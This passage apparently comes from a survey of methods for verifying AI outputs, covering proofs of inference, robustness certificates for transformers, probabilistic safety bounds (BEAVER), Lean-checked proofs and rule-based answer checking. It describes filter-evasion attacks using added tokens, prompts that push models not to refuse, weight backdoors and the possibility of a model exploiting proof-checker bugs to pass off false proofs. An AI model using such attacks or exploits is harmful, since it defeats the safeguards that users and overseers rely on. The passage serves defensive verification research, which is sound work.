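These times are not directly comparable. DeepProve ran on ordinary processors, while Sable and FlashProve each used one powerful graphics card. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the text, whereas Sable checks every token of the reply.

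Proving is still much slower than running the model. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, although a proof for 4,096 tokens costs only about 6.4 cents. That proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check, which may suit an auditor but not someone waiting for a reply. A lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* reveals only the values along selected paths through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker because cheating elsewhere in the network may go unnoticed.

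Many companies also want to keep their weights secret. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose a private model. FlashProve uses zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the weights, but one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit by hiding the weights with fresh random values in every proof.

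None of these proofs shows that the reply is true. If a language model invents a date, the provider can still prove that the committed model produced it. Likewise, if an attacker alters an input and changes the decision, a valid proof would still confirm that the new decision is the model's output for the altered input. The commitment identifies the weights but doesn't show whether they contain a backdoor.

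Exact integer arithmetic prevents backdoors that depend on the order of additions, because integers give the same sum in any order. If a verifier also proved local robustness for the same integer function, its certificate would apply to the program that ran. Nobody has yet done this for a model of Sable's size.

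## How far verification reaches into large language models

Cryptographic proofs can already cover a model with 401 billion parameters because they check only the calculation that produced the output. A robustness proof has to cover the calculation for every input in the perturbation set, which has limited researchers to much smaller language models. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier attempt to verify the output of a language model as large as GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters.

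### How a language model chooses the next token

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small). The embeddings pass through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses attention to combine information from different tokens, then runs an ordinary feed-forward network on each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Networks built this way are called transformers.

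Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. To update a token, it multiplies the numbers in that token's query by the matching numbers in another token's key and adds up the products, which gives a score s for that other token. The softmax function then turns the scores for all K tokens into weights:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K))

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output is the average of the tokens' values, using these weights.

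### Multiplying two uncertain numbers

An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, so linear bounds stay linear. Attention multiplies queries by keys, which both depend on the input, so the bounds do not stay linear.

Suppose a query number q and a key number k can each be anything from 0 to 2. Their product forms a curved surface, so a verifier has to replace it with flat planes above and below. Two planes fit closely from below:

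q × k ≥ 0

q × k ≥ 2q + 2k − 4

The first bound is exact when q or k is 0, and the second is exact when either is 2. At the midpoint, where q and k are both 1, each bound gives 0 although the product is 1. A single attention score in GPT-2 Small sums 64 such products, so these errors accumulate.

A verifier from 2020 used the same one of the two planes for every product. Liu, Zhang and Zhao observed in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) that the better of the two bounds is a ReLU, here max(0, 2q + 2k − 4). A verifier can therefore adjust the slope of a line below the ReLU, as α-CROWN does, to choose the best mixture of the two planes for each product.

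Liu and colleagues tested this on ten models that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. They let the embedding of one word change and searched for the largest change they could certify. On one-layer models, the new method did about as well as the old one. On six-layer models, it certified changes up to 3.6 times as large, but the average time on film reviews rose from 11 to 974 seconds. A quicker version, which picks one plane for each product by a simple rule, took 13 seconds and certified changes up to 1.8 times as large. Most of these models use simplified normalisation, which probably makes them easier to verify than standard transformers.

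### Bounding the softmax

Softmax is difficult to bound because each weight depends on every score. Suppose attention averages three tokens with values 1, 2 and 5, and e^s for each score s can be anything from 1 to 2. Each weight then lies between 0.2 and 0.5. A verifier that treats the weights separately has to allow all three to be 0.2 at once, which gives a lower bound of 0.2 × (1 + 2 + 5) = 1.6. That case is impossible because the weights would add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

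*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives a fast way to compute the exact minimum. It proves that the minimum occurs when some number of the lowest-valued tokens have their highest possible scores and all the others have their lowest. With K tokens, this leaves only K + 1 cases to check. In the example, the four cases give 2.67, 2.25, 2.2 and 2.67, so the minimum is 2.2.

On a small single-layer attention model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, this raised the share of correct decisions certified at ε = 0.03 from 20.3% to 77.8%. On a similar single-layer model that recognises all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On a model with one complete transformer layer that classifies clothing images, certified accuracy at ε = 0.02 rose from 5.6% to 14.0%.

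Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method can get a better bound from the ranges of the scores and the values alone. To get tighter bounds, a verifier has to track how the scores depend on one another. For example, two scores that depend on the same word may never reach their highest values at the same time. Tracking these dependencies for every pair of tokens would take much more computation.

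### Depth and memory

Errors also grow from layer to layer. Suppose a layer turns (x1, x2) into ((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2). Applying it twice returns the original x1 and x2, but interval bounds double in width because they ignore that both outputs depend on the same inputs. After 20 such layers, the intervals are 1,024 times too wide.

Linear relaxation avoids this error, but it loses some precision at every product, softmax and activation function. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* shows how quickly looser bounds inside a network can spoil the final result. In one test on digit classifiers, the verifier used intervals instead of linear relaxation for some hidden layers. This changed the output bounds by less than a millionth in a two-layer network, by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six.

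The same paper also tries to overcome the memory limit of a single graphics card. Dividing a network's weights between two cards cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. But during branch and bound, most of the memory holds the adjustable slopes for all the subproblems. A digit network with 1.5 megabytes of weights needed about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, so dividing the weights saved no memory.

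The only transformer in those tests has about 75,000 parameters, similar to the vision transformers in the 2025 VNN-COMP competition. Verifying it took about a gigabyte of memory on each card. LipNeXt, the certified image classifier with 2 billion parameters, avoids these difficulties by leaving out attention.

### Results on GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues get further by representing each set of values with polynomials, which can express the product of a query and a key exactly. They also require the softmax weights to add up to 1. They approximate all the earlier layers together, rather than bounding them one by one, using a linear function around the actual input plus an allowance for the error.

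The perturbation set lets every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε. The table shows how often the method certified that the result stays the same, and how often an attack failed to change it. The true rate cannot be higher than the attack figure. The result is the token that gets the most attention in the first three rows, and the model's next token in the last row.

| Model | What stays the same | ε | Certified | Attack failed | Time per case |
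|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Most-attended token, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| GPT-2 Small | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | Most-attended token, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |
| GPT-2 Small | Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |

The 90% rate in the last row leaves out more than 50,000 other tokens, any of which might become the most likely. When Zhang and colleagues included them, the rate fell to 40%, or 20 of 50 texts. The result for GPT-2 Medium covers only attention in one layer, so it doesn't show that the model's output is stable.

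Only the first-layer results are complete proofs. For everything deeper, the program estimates the error of the linear approximation by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor, which is 2 for GPT-2's output. A proven limit on this error exists, but it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate in a small test model, so using it would probably leave few certificates. Because sampling can miss the worst case, the results for GPT-2's output are strong evidence rather than certificates, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their results as sound. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 tests.

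The first-layer proofs may be more useful for understanding models. Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with different weights. Earlier research had identified two heads in the first layer that detect repeated words. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify the most-attended token in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

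### What an embedding change means in words

A small change to an image's pixel values gives another image that a camera could produce, but only certain embeddings correspond to tokens. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the change needed to turn a token into its nearest neighbour. The original is therefore the only text among the infinitely many inputs in the perturbation set. A certificate for changes of this size does not cover typing errors or synonyms, and someone who can only type a prompt could not produce any input it covers except the original.

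A larger ε would include other words, but not necessarily words with similar meanings. Words like "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences, so the proof might fail on a change that ought to alter the answer. Liu and colleagues concede that a region of embeddings may contain few meaningful words, and they suggest combining their method with regions drawn around chosen words.

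Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with BERT-tiny, a small model, using regions that contain five paraphrases of a sentence and are up to 3,500 times as wide as the usual ones. They certified facts about attention in these regions, but not the model's output.

If the list of allowed replacements is short, a system may not need a verifier. Suppose a sentence has ten words with five synonyms each. If only one word can be replaced, there are 50 other sentences, and the system can run the model on all of them. If any combination of words can be replaced, there are about 60 million, too many to run for one decision. A verifier would help in the second case if its bounds were tight enough.

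Statistical methods are less demanding than formal verification. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) applies them to changes not chosen by an attacker, and finds that unmodified models can be certified on some tasks, but only to a limited extent.

### Deleting and masking tokens

Some certificates do cover real changes to a text. Erase-and-Check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2023, protects a filter that screens prompts for harmful requests. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful prompt past a filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens. Erase-and-Check removes up to d tokens in every allowed way, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

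If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original harmful prompt, so the added tokens cannot prevent rejection if the filter flags the original. The proof works for any filter, whatever its size, but the number of versions depends heavily on where the attacker can add tokens. The table gives the number for a 100-token prompt when d is 20.

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
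|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

With scattered tokens, only a very small d is practical. When d is 3, there are 166,751 versions.

Checking more versions also causes more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, checking 21 versions could reject up to 21% of harmless prompts. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi point out that this kind of certificate applies to a wrapper around the language model. It doesn't limit what the model writes in reply to a prompt that passes.

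Randomised masking adapts randomised smoothing to text. A program makes many copies of a text and hides most of the words in each at random. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label wins. Suppose the text has 100 words and each copy keeps 10. An attacker who replaces one word affects only the 10% of copies that keep it, so the winning class loses at most 10 percentage points. Replacing five words affects about 42% of the copies, so the class needs about 92% of the vote to be safe. Replacing seven affects 53%, so even a unanimous vote is not enough.

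Keeping fewer words in each copy would allow for more replacements but give the classifier less information. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many words the attacker replaces, though a reliable vote may still take thousands. Masking also needs a fixed set of classes. If a model writes a paragraph for each copy, almost no two paragraphs will be identical, so there are no matching answers to count as votes.

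### Answers built one token at a time

A certificate for the next token covers only one step of an answer. The model adds that token to the text, runs again and chooses another, often by sampling from its predicted probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers even without an attack. When tokens are sampled, a more natural property to verify is the probability that the answer is acceptable.

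*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on this probability for a single prompt. It needs an oracle, a deterministic program that accepts or rejects a complete answer. Because *BEAVER* leaves the prompt unchanged, it does not pass ranges of values through the network, and so avoids the problems with products, softmax and depth. A larger model only makes each run slower.

BEAVER builds a tree of partial answers. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unfinished item:

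1. If it is a partial answer, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probabilities of all the next tokens, and adds these as new branches.
2. If it is a complete answer, BEAVER runs the oracle on it.

The lower bound is the total probability of the answers the oracle has accepted, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected. The gap between the bounds is the probability still unresolved, so they are correct whenever the program stops.

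Wadhwa and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for a command that lists all files in a folder. The oracle rejects any answer that contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" or "/etc/passwd". The model starts with "ls" 60% of the time and then continues with "-la" 60% of the time, so the partial answer "ls -la" has a probability of 0.36. The model usually stops there, so the complete answer "ls -la" has a probability of 0.30. The table shows the four answers that the oracle checks.

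| Runs of the model so far | Complete answer | Probability | Oracle | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ls -la | 0.30 | Accepts | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | ls | 0.18 | Accepts | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 7 | echo ~ | 0.10 | Accepts | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 8 | rm -rf /home | 0.09 | Rejects | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER stops here because every remaining item has a probability below the chosen tolerance of 0.08. The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 58% and 91%.

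Some oracles can reject an answer before it is complete. An answer that starts with "rm" is unacceptable however it continues, so BEAVER could reject "rm" (0.12) and "chmod" (0.05) as soon as they appear. This would lower the upper bound to 0.83 and save three runs.

Taking the most probable item first is the best possible order. A partial answer is never less probable than its continuations, so any method that explores the tree this way has to expand every partial answer whose probability is above the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those.

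### Results on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters

The paper first appeared in December 2025, and these results come from a later revision. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. The prompts included instructions that push the model to misbehave, for example by telling it not to refuse. They call a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable answer is at least 90%, risky if it is lower, and open if the bounds don't settle which it is.

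| Model | Insecure code: risky | Safe | Open | Toxic text: risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 54 | 143 | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 | 59 | 124 | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 | 19 | 161 | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 | 57 | 146 | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 | 25 | 120 | 279 | 1 | 20 |

In both tasks, answers could have at most 32 tokens. Checking each prompt took about two minutes, but the program checked 32 prompts at once, so a set of 300 took less than 25 minutes. The third task tested whether models reveal real email addresses, with at most 16 tokens per answer. Each prompt took 3.5 seconds to check, and each model was risky on about half of the prompts.

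Because the 300 prompts were a random sample, the results also give a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the whole collection they came from. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the email prompts are risky for every model. The paper's introduction applies this figure to all three tasks, but its results give only 14% for toxic text from Qwen3-4B.

For toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method and used less than a quarter as many model runs. The sampling method draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the different ones it finds, so a repeated answer adds nothing. An ordinary statistical test would be a stronger baseline. On average, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's probability on these prompts goes to toxic answers, so about 20 of 30 random answers would be toxic, which is overwhelming evidence that the rate is above 10%. Drawing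 30 answers takes at most 960 runs, compared with BEAVER's average of 595. BEAVER's main advantage is that its bounds don't depend on which answers happen to be drawn.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that computes only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, so it can show that a prompt is risky but not that it is safe. Wadhwa and colleagues tested their own version of this method on Gemma-3-12B with 50 toxicity prompts. It certified 20 of them as risky, while BEAVER certified 47.

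Rounding affects these results too. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the check, 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts changed category because the software returned slightly different probabilities. The bounds are therefore sound for the probabilities from one run but may not hold exactly for the next.

### Longer answers

BEAVER works poorly when a model has many ways to continue. Suppose every step offers two equally likely tokens. After ten steps there are 1,024 partial answers, each with a probability just below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there without having checked any complete answer, and the bounds would still be 0 and 1.

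Lowering the tolerance helps slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the coding task, reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of runs from 219 to 6,126 and still left 99 of the 300 prompts open. Less random settings help much more: only 9 prompts stayed open when unlikely tokens were excluded, using settings like those of many deployed systems. The resulting bounds apply only to a system that uses the same settings.

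Good behaviour can be harder to certify than bad behaviour, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning is too long to explore as a tree, so they sampled it and applied BEAVER only to the short answer that followed. In 301 cases, the reasoning ended with a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified only one of these answers as safe and nine as risky. Most of the others remained undecided because each wording of the refusal had a very low probability.

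### Frontier models

The largest model in the BEAVER tests, Llama-3.3-70B, is much less capable than frontier models. BEAVER needs the probabilities of all the likely next tokens, so outsiders usually can't run it on a model they reach through an online service. The developers of frontier models have these probabilities and could run BEAVER, at least for short answers.

Methods that bound the values inside the network are much further behind. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), SMT solvers and abstract interpretation, which includes bound propagation, still apply only to small networks. The paper predicts that progress in abstract interpretation will make some properties provable for models with billions of parameters. The GPT-2 results are not encouraging, because GPT-2 Medium has only about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small,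 but checking attention in its second layer took more than 100 times as long, even with an ε half as large.

### Why BEAVER is a check before release

BEAVER's bounds describe all the answers a model might give to a prompt, so they are most useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Checking before release matters especially for open models, because anyone who downloads one can remove the filters around it. The developer has to choose the prompts in advance, and the bounds don't apply to a prompt that differs by even one word.

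The bounds are of little use for checking a live answer. If the model answers the request for a file list with "rm -rf /home", knowing that between 58% and 91% of its possible answers are acceptable doesn't show whether this one is. The oracle can check this by searching the answer for "rm", which takes almost no time and doesn't involve the network.

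## Checking the answer instead of the network

If a program can test an answer directly, nobody has to prove anything about the network that produced it. For example, searching a command for "rm" works equally well whether GPT-2, a frontier model or a person wrote it. But the test has to reject every wrong answer, and for many questions nobody knows how to write one that does.

### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

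Suppose a user asks for the prime factors of 8,633 and a model answers 89 and 97. Multiplying them gives 8,633, and a few divisions show that both are prime, so the answer is right. If the model had answered 83 and 101, the product would be 8,383 and the check would fail.

Finding the factors by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions. The difference in work between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. For a number with hundreds of digits, a computer can still check the factors by multiplying them in well under a second, but finding them can take years.

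*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the general pattern of a powerful prover finding evidence and a much weaker verifier checking it. The prover can be any model, even an unreliable one. *Position* (2026), which argues for pairing neural networks with symbolic checkers, similarly says that the system is safe from wrong answers as long as a sound checker must approve every answer. A model that is usually wrong would waste time but cause no other harm.

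Cryptographic proofs of inference show which model produced an answer. These checks show that the answer meets a condition, whichever model produced it.

### Mathematical proofs

Lean, the proof assistant behind TorchLean, checks proofs written in a formal language. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and gives the step 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the definitions and a fixed set of logical rules. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

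A rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false, so it is like a verifier's "unknown". *Position* cites a 2025 system that proved 95.08% of the competition mathematics problems in miniF2F. For the other 5%, it had no accepted proof, so a user would get no answer instead of a wrong one.

The user still has to trust the kernel and the formal statement, and the statement is easier to get wrong. Suppose someone wants to prove that a budget's spending does not exceed its income, and writes this as income − spending ≥ 0. If the amounts are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction returns 0 when the true result is negative, so 20 − 30 equals 0. The statement is then true of every budget, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it even if spending exceeds income.

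### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only Lean code, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

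Nobody could check that by reading it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof was correct. It answered four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted on November 12:

1. Is the formal statement right? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
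3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found that they matched. Without this comparison, an altered definition somewhere in the 17 million lines could have made the theorem trivial.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This check is needed because a Lean author can declare any statement an axiom, so a dishonest proof could assume its conclusion. One independent checker checked the whole proof in 28 minutes.

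The kernel can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. A model could in principle exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them, and there are now 36. Breitner's own checker, con-leche, comes with its own formal proof and was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

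Checking the formal proof does not check any explanation that comes with it. According to Torres's summary, an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. Lean's acceptance of the formal proof therefore did not show that the written argument was correct.

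### Programs with proofs

Suppose a model writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program sets m to the first item, then replaces m with each larger item it reaches. The specification requires the final m to be at least as large as every item and to be one of the items.

The model also supplies a loop invariant, a fact that stays true throughout the loop. Here it is "m is the largest item so far". A checker such as Dafny proves that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that it implies the specification when the loop ends. The proof covers every non-empty list, so the program's answers need no further checks.

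If the specification left out its second part, a program that returned the largest item plus 1 would also pass. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that when software infers the specification from a description, tests or code, a weak specification can pass the checker without capturing what the program was meant to do. Someone should therefore read the specification, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

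Verified programs can already do demanding work. For example, con-leche accepted the full Riemann proof on the day of its release. But the proof of the robustness certifier that Tobler and colleagues built assumed exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the rounding in real networks. If AI can write 17 million lines of Lean that the kernel accepts, writing proofs about ordinary programs will probably not be the main obstacle for long, and getting the specification and its assumptions right may be harder.

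### Constrained decoding

Most answers from language models are neither proofs nor programs, but a system can still guarantee their form. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which the model can choose only tokens that keep the output grammatically valid.

Suppose an airline's software accepts only "approve" or "refuse". The model assigns a 60% probability to "Unfortunately", 30% to "refuse" and 10% to "approve". The system rules out "Unfortunately" and rescales "refuse" to 75% and "approve" to 25%. Every finished answer will then have the right form.

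The guarantee doesn't cover whether the airline should refuse. Restricting the output to two words can even hide uncertainty, because a model that would otherwise have requested the booking date now has to output one of them. A third option, such as "unsure", would avoid this. A grammar can also enforce simple limits, such as a maximum refund of $500, but it can't determine whether the customer is owed anything.

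### Checking an answer against written rules

To check that, the system needs the airline's policy in logical form. Suppose passengers get a refund if their flight is at least five hours late and they don't travel, and otherwise get nothing. The rule is:

refund = true exactly when delay ≥ 5 and travelled = false

A customer writes that the flight was six hours late and that they went home instead. The chatbot replies that they are due a refund. A language model translates this exchange into logic:

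- Premise: delay = 6 and travelled = false
- Conclusion: refund = true

A solver then looks for a case in which the rule and the premise hold but the conclusion is false. No such case exists, so the answer follows from the policy. If the customer had not mentioned going home, the solver would find a counterexample with travelled = true, and the chatbot would need to ask whether the customer had travelled.

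Suppose another customer writes, "I didn't travel until midnight because the flight was six hours late." This customer did fly, so the policy doesn't allow a refund. But a careless translation could turn "didn't travel" into travelled = false. The solver would reason correctly from this false premise and again find no counterexample, so the system would wrongly approve a refund.

An error in translating the policy is worse because it affects every later decision. If the rule left out travelled = false, the system would approve a refund for everyone on a late flight.

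Some models translate much more accurately than others. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) had models explain access-control policies, which set out who may use which resources, and then rebuild the policies from their own explanations. The best reasoning model's version was equivalent to the original 93.7% of the time, compared with at most 45.8% for models without reasoning.

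### RvLLM

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *RvLLM*, had an expert write the rules by hand and used a language model only to translate the text being checked. One rule comes from Singapore's railway regulations, which ban chewing gum on railway premises:

InRailway(x) ⇒ not ChewGum(x)

Each term has a description in ordinary English, which the model uses to interpret the text. In one story, Alex is chewing gum on a train when the gum flies out onto a stranger's shirt. The model records that both people are on railway premises and that Alex is chewing gum. The rule implies that Alex is not chewing gum, so RvLLM reports a contradiction. It reports none for the stranger, because nothing in the story indicates whether the stranger was chewing gum.

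The researchers tested this on 304 scenarios, 280 of which contained a violation. One researcher spent three days writing 31 of the 53 regulations as rules. The table shows results for four of the 13 models, each of which also did its own translation.

| Model | Violations found: model alone | With RvLLM | Safe scenarios cleared: model alone | With RvLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 11.8% | 30.0% | 100% | 100% |
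| GPT-4.1 | 57.7% | 81.1% | 95.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 82.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 87.0% | 82.6% |

The combined system reports a violation if either the model or RvLLM finds one. Adding any second detector this way can increase both the violations found and the false alarms, but can't reduce either. The gain still looks worthwhile for GPT-4.1, where adding RvLLM raised the share of violations found by 23 percentage points and produced about one more false alarm. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms mainly to translation errors.

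RvLLM can also test a model's answers against each other. Suppose a model claims that 15.12 is greater than 15.2. Multiplying both numbers by 10 preserves their order, so if the claim is true, 151.2 must also be greater than 152. RvLLM asks the model whether it is, and if the model answers no, at least one of its two answers is wrong. Each of the 13 models answered 100 such questions. Among the questions RvLLM could process, it exposed 118 of 122 wrong answers and raised 14 false alarms. This method can't catch a model that makes the same mistake both times.

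### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that uses language models to write the rules as well. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a later version of a paper that Bayless, Buliani and colleagues released in November 2025. It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns a company's policy document into logical rules. Staff can inspect, test and correct them.
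2. When a chatbot answers a question, the service makes three separate translations of the exchange into premises and conclusions.
3. A solver checks whether the translations agree in meaning. By default, all three must agree.
4. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules and approves the answer only if it must be true. Otherwise it reports the problem, with the conflicting rules or an example of how the answer could be false.

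In one example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park in the low season. Admission costs $35.75 with the senior discount and tax, and two Claude models accepted the answer. The solver found that buying $9 of park credit first lowers the total to $35.34.

The main test used 563 answers to questions about 59 policy documents. Nobody corrected the automatically written rules. The service judged each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions. The answer was valid in 1,131 of these.

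The paper reports a "soundness" of 99.4%, meaning that 99.4% of all decisions were not false approvals. There were 10 false approvals. A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The word has a weaker meaning here than in formal verification, where a sound method never certifies anything false.

| Method | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Invalid answers approved (of 558) | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
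|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Language model as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

The service approved only 15% of the valid answers, and about one approval in 18 was wrong. A customer who receives an approved answer would care most about the second figure. An and colleagues prefer their measure because companies running chatbots want to know how likely any given request is to end in a false approval. They also argue that a rejection does little harm, since the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person.

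The language-model judge approved almost four times as many valid answers as Amazon's service, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable. However, it also approved 49 invalid answers, compared with 10 for Amazon's service. Amazon's service is better if a false approval is very harmful, but the 99.4% figure exaggerates its advantage.

Several hours spent correcting the rules for Ryanair's refund policy by hand raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut false approvals from two to none. The test included only 18 invalid answers, so the true rate of false approvals could still be as high as 15%.

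One of the errors involved two passages in the policy. The first denies refunds to people who didn't travel on a flight that operated, but a later one allows them for people who were denied boarding. The automatic rules contradicted each other because they didn't treat the later passage as an exception to the first. The policy is also unclear about whether passengers who do travel after a five-hour delay can get a refund. A solver can't resolve that ambiguity because the airline has to decide what it meant.

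Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is slow for a live chat. Sending rejected answers back for revision takes longer, but on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Each revision also gives the service another chance to approve a wrong answer. On 14 questions whose answers were not in the source documents, the service approved one answer after up to ten revisions, while a single language-model judge approved all 14.

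*PolicyGuard* (2026), which checks contracts against company policies, also uses explicit rules and a logical solver. It was 93.4% accurate, compared with 76.1% for a language model working from the raw policy. The paper suggests that extracting the facts precisely matters more than the model's general reasoning ability.

### Models that prove their own answers

If the question is already mathematical, there is nothing to translate, and developers can train a model to supply the evidence along with its answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call this a self-proving model. After giving an answer, the model has to convince a verifier, which is a fixed program that people have designed and analysed. The verifier must meet two conditions:

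- Completeness: for every question, some prover can always convince it of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can convince it with a probability above s, the soundness error.

The experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The proof is the pair −1 and 3, because −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. If the model answered 3, no valid pair would exist, because every such sum is a multiple of 6. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer, which means the soundness error is zero.

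Amit and colleagues trained a model with 6.3 million parameters to find the greatest common divisor of pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Without proofs, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. Trained on examples with proofs, it gave a right answer and a valid proof for 60.3% of pairs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%. Showing the model intermediate steps of the calculation during training worked best, at 96.0%. An ordinary program can compute these divisors instantly, so the experiment is a demonstration of the training methods.

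Other verifiers use random questions to test an answer. If a wrong answer has at most a 1/2 chance of passing each independent round, it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds. Interactive proofs of this kind can establish claims that have no known short written proof, such as the claim that a large logic puzzle has no solution.

The soundness error s limits the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer, but it doesn't directly limit the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If s is 1% and a model is right only 1% of the time but always proves its right answers, about half of the accepted answers could be wrong. More rounds would reduce that share by making s much smaller.

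These methods train a separate model for each task, and each task needs its own verifier.

### Questions without a good checker

Even when a question is precise, checking its answer can take a lot of computation. A program can easily confirm that a delivery route visits every customer and is shorter than 500 kilometres, but confirming that no shorter route exists is usually much harder.

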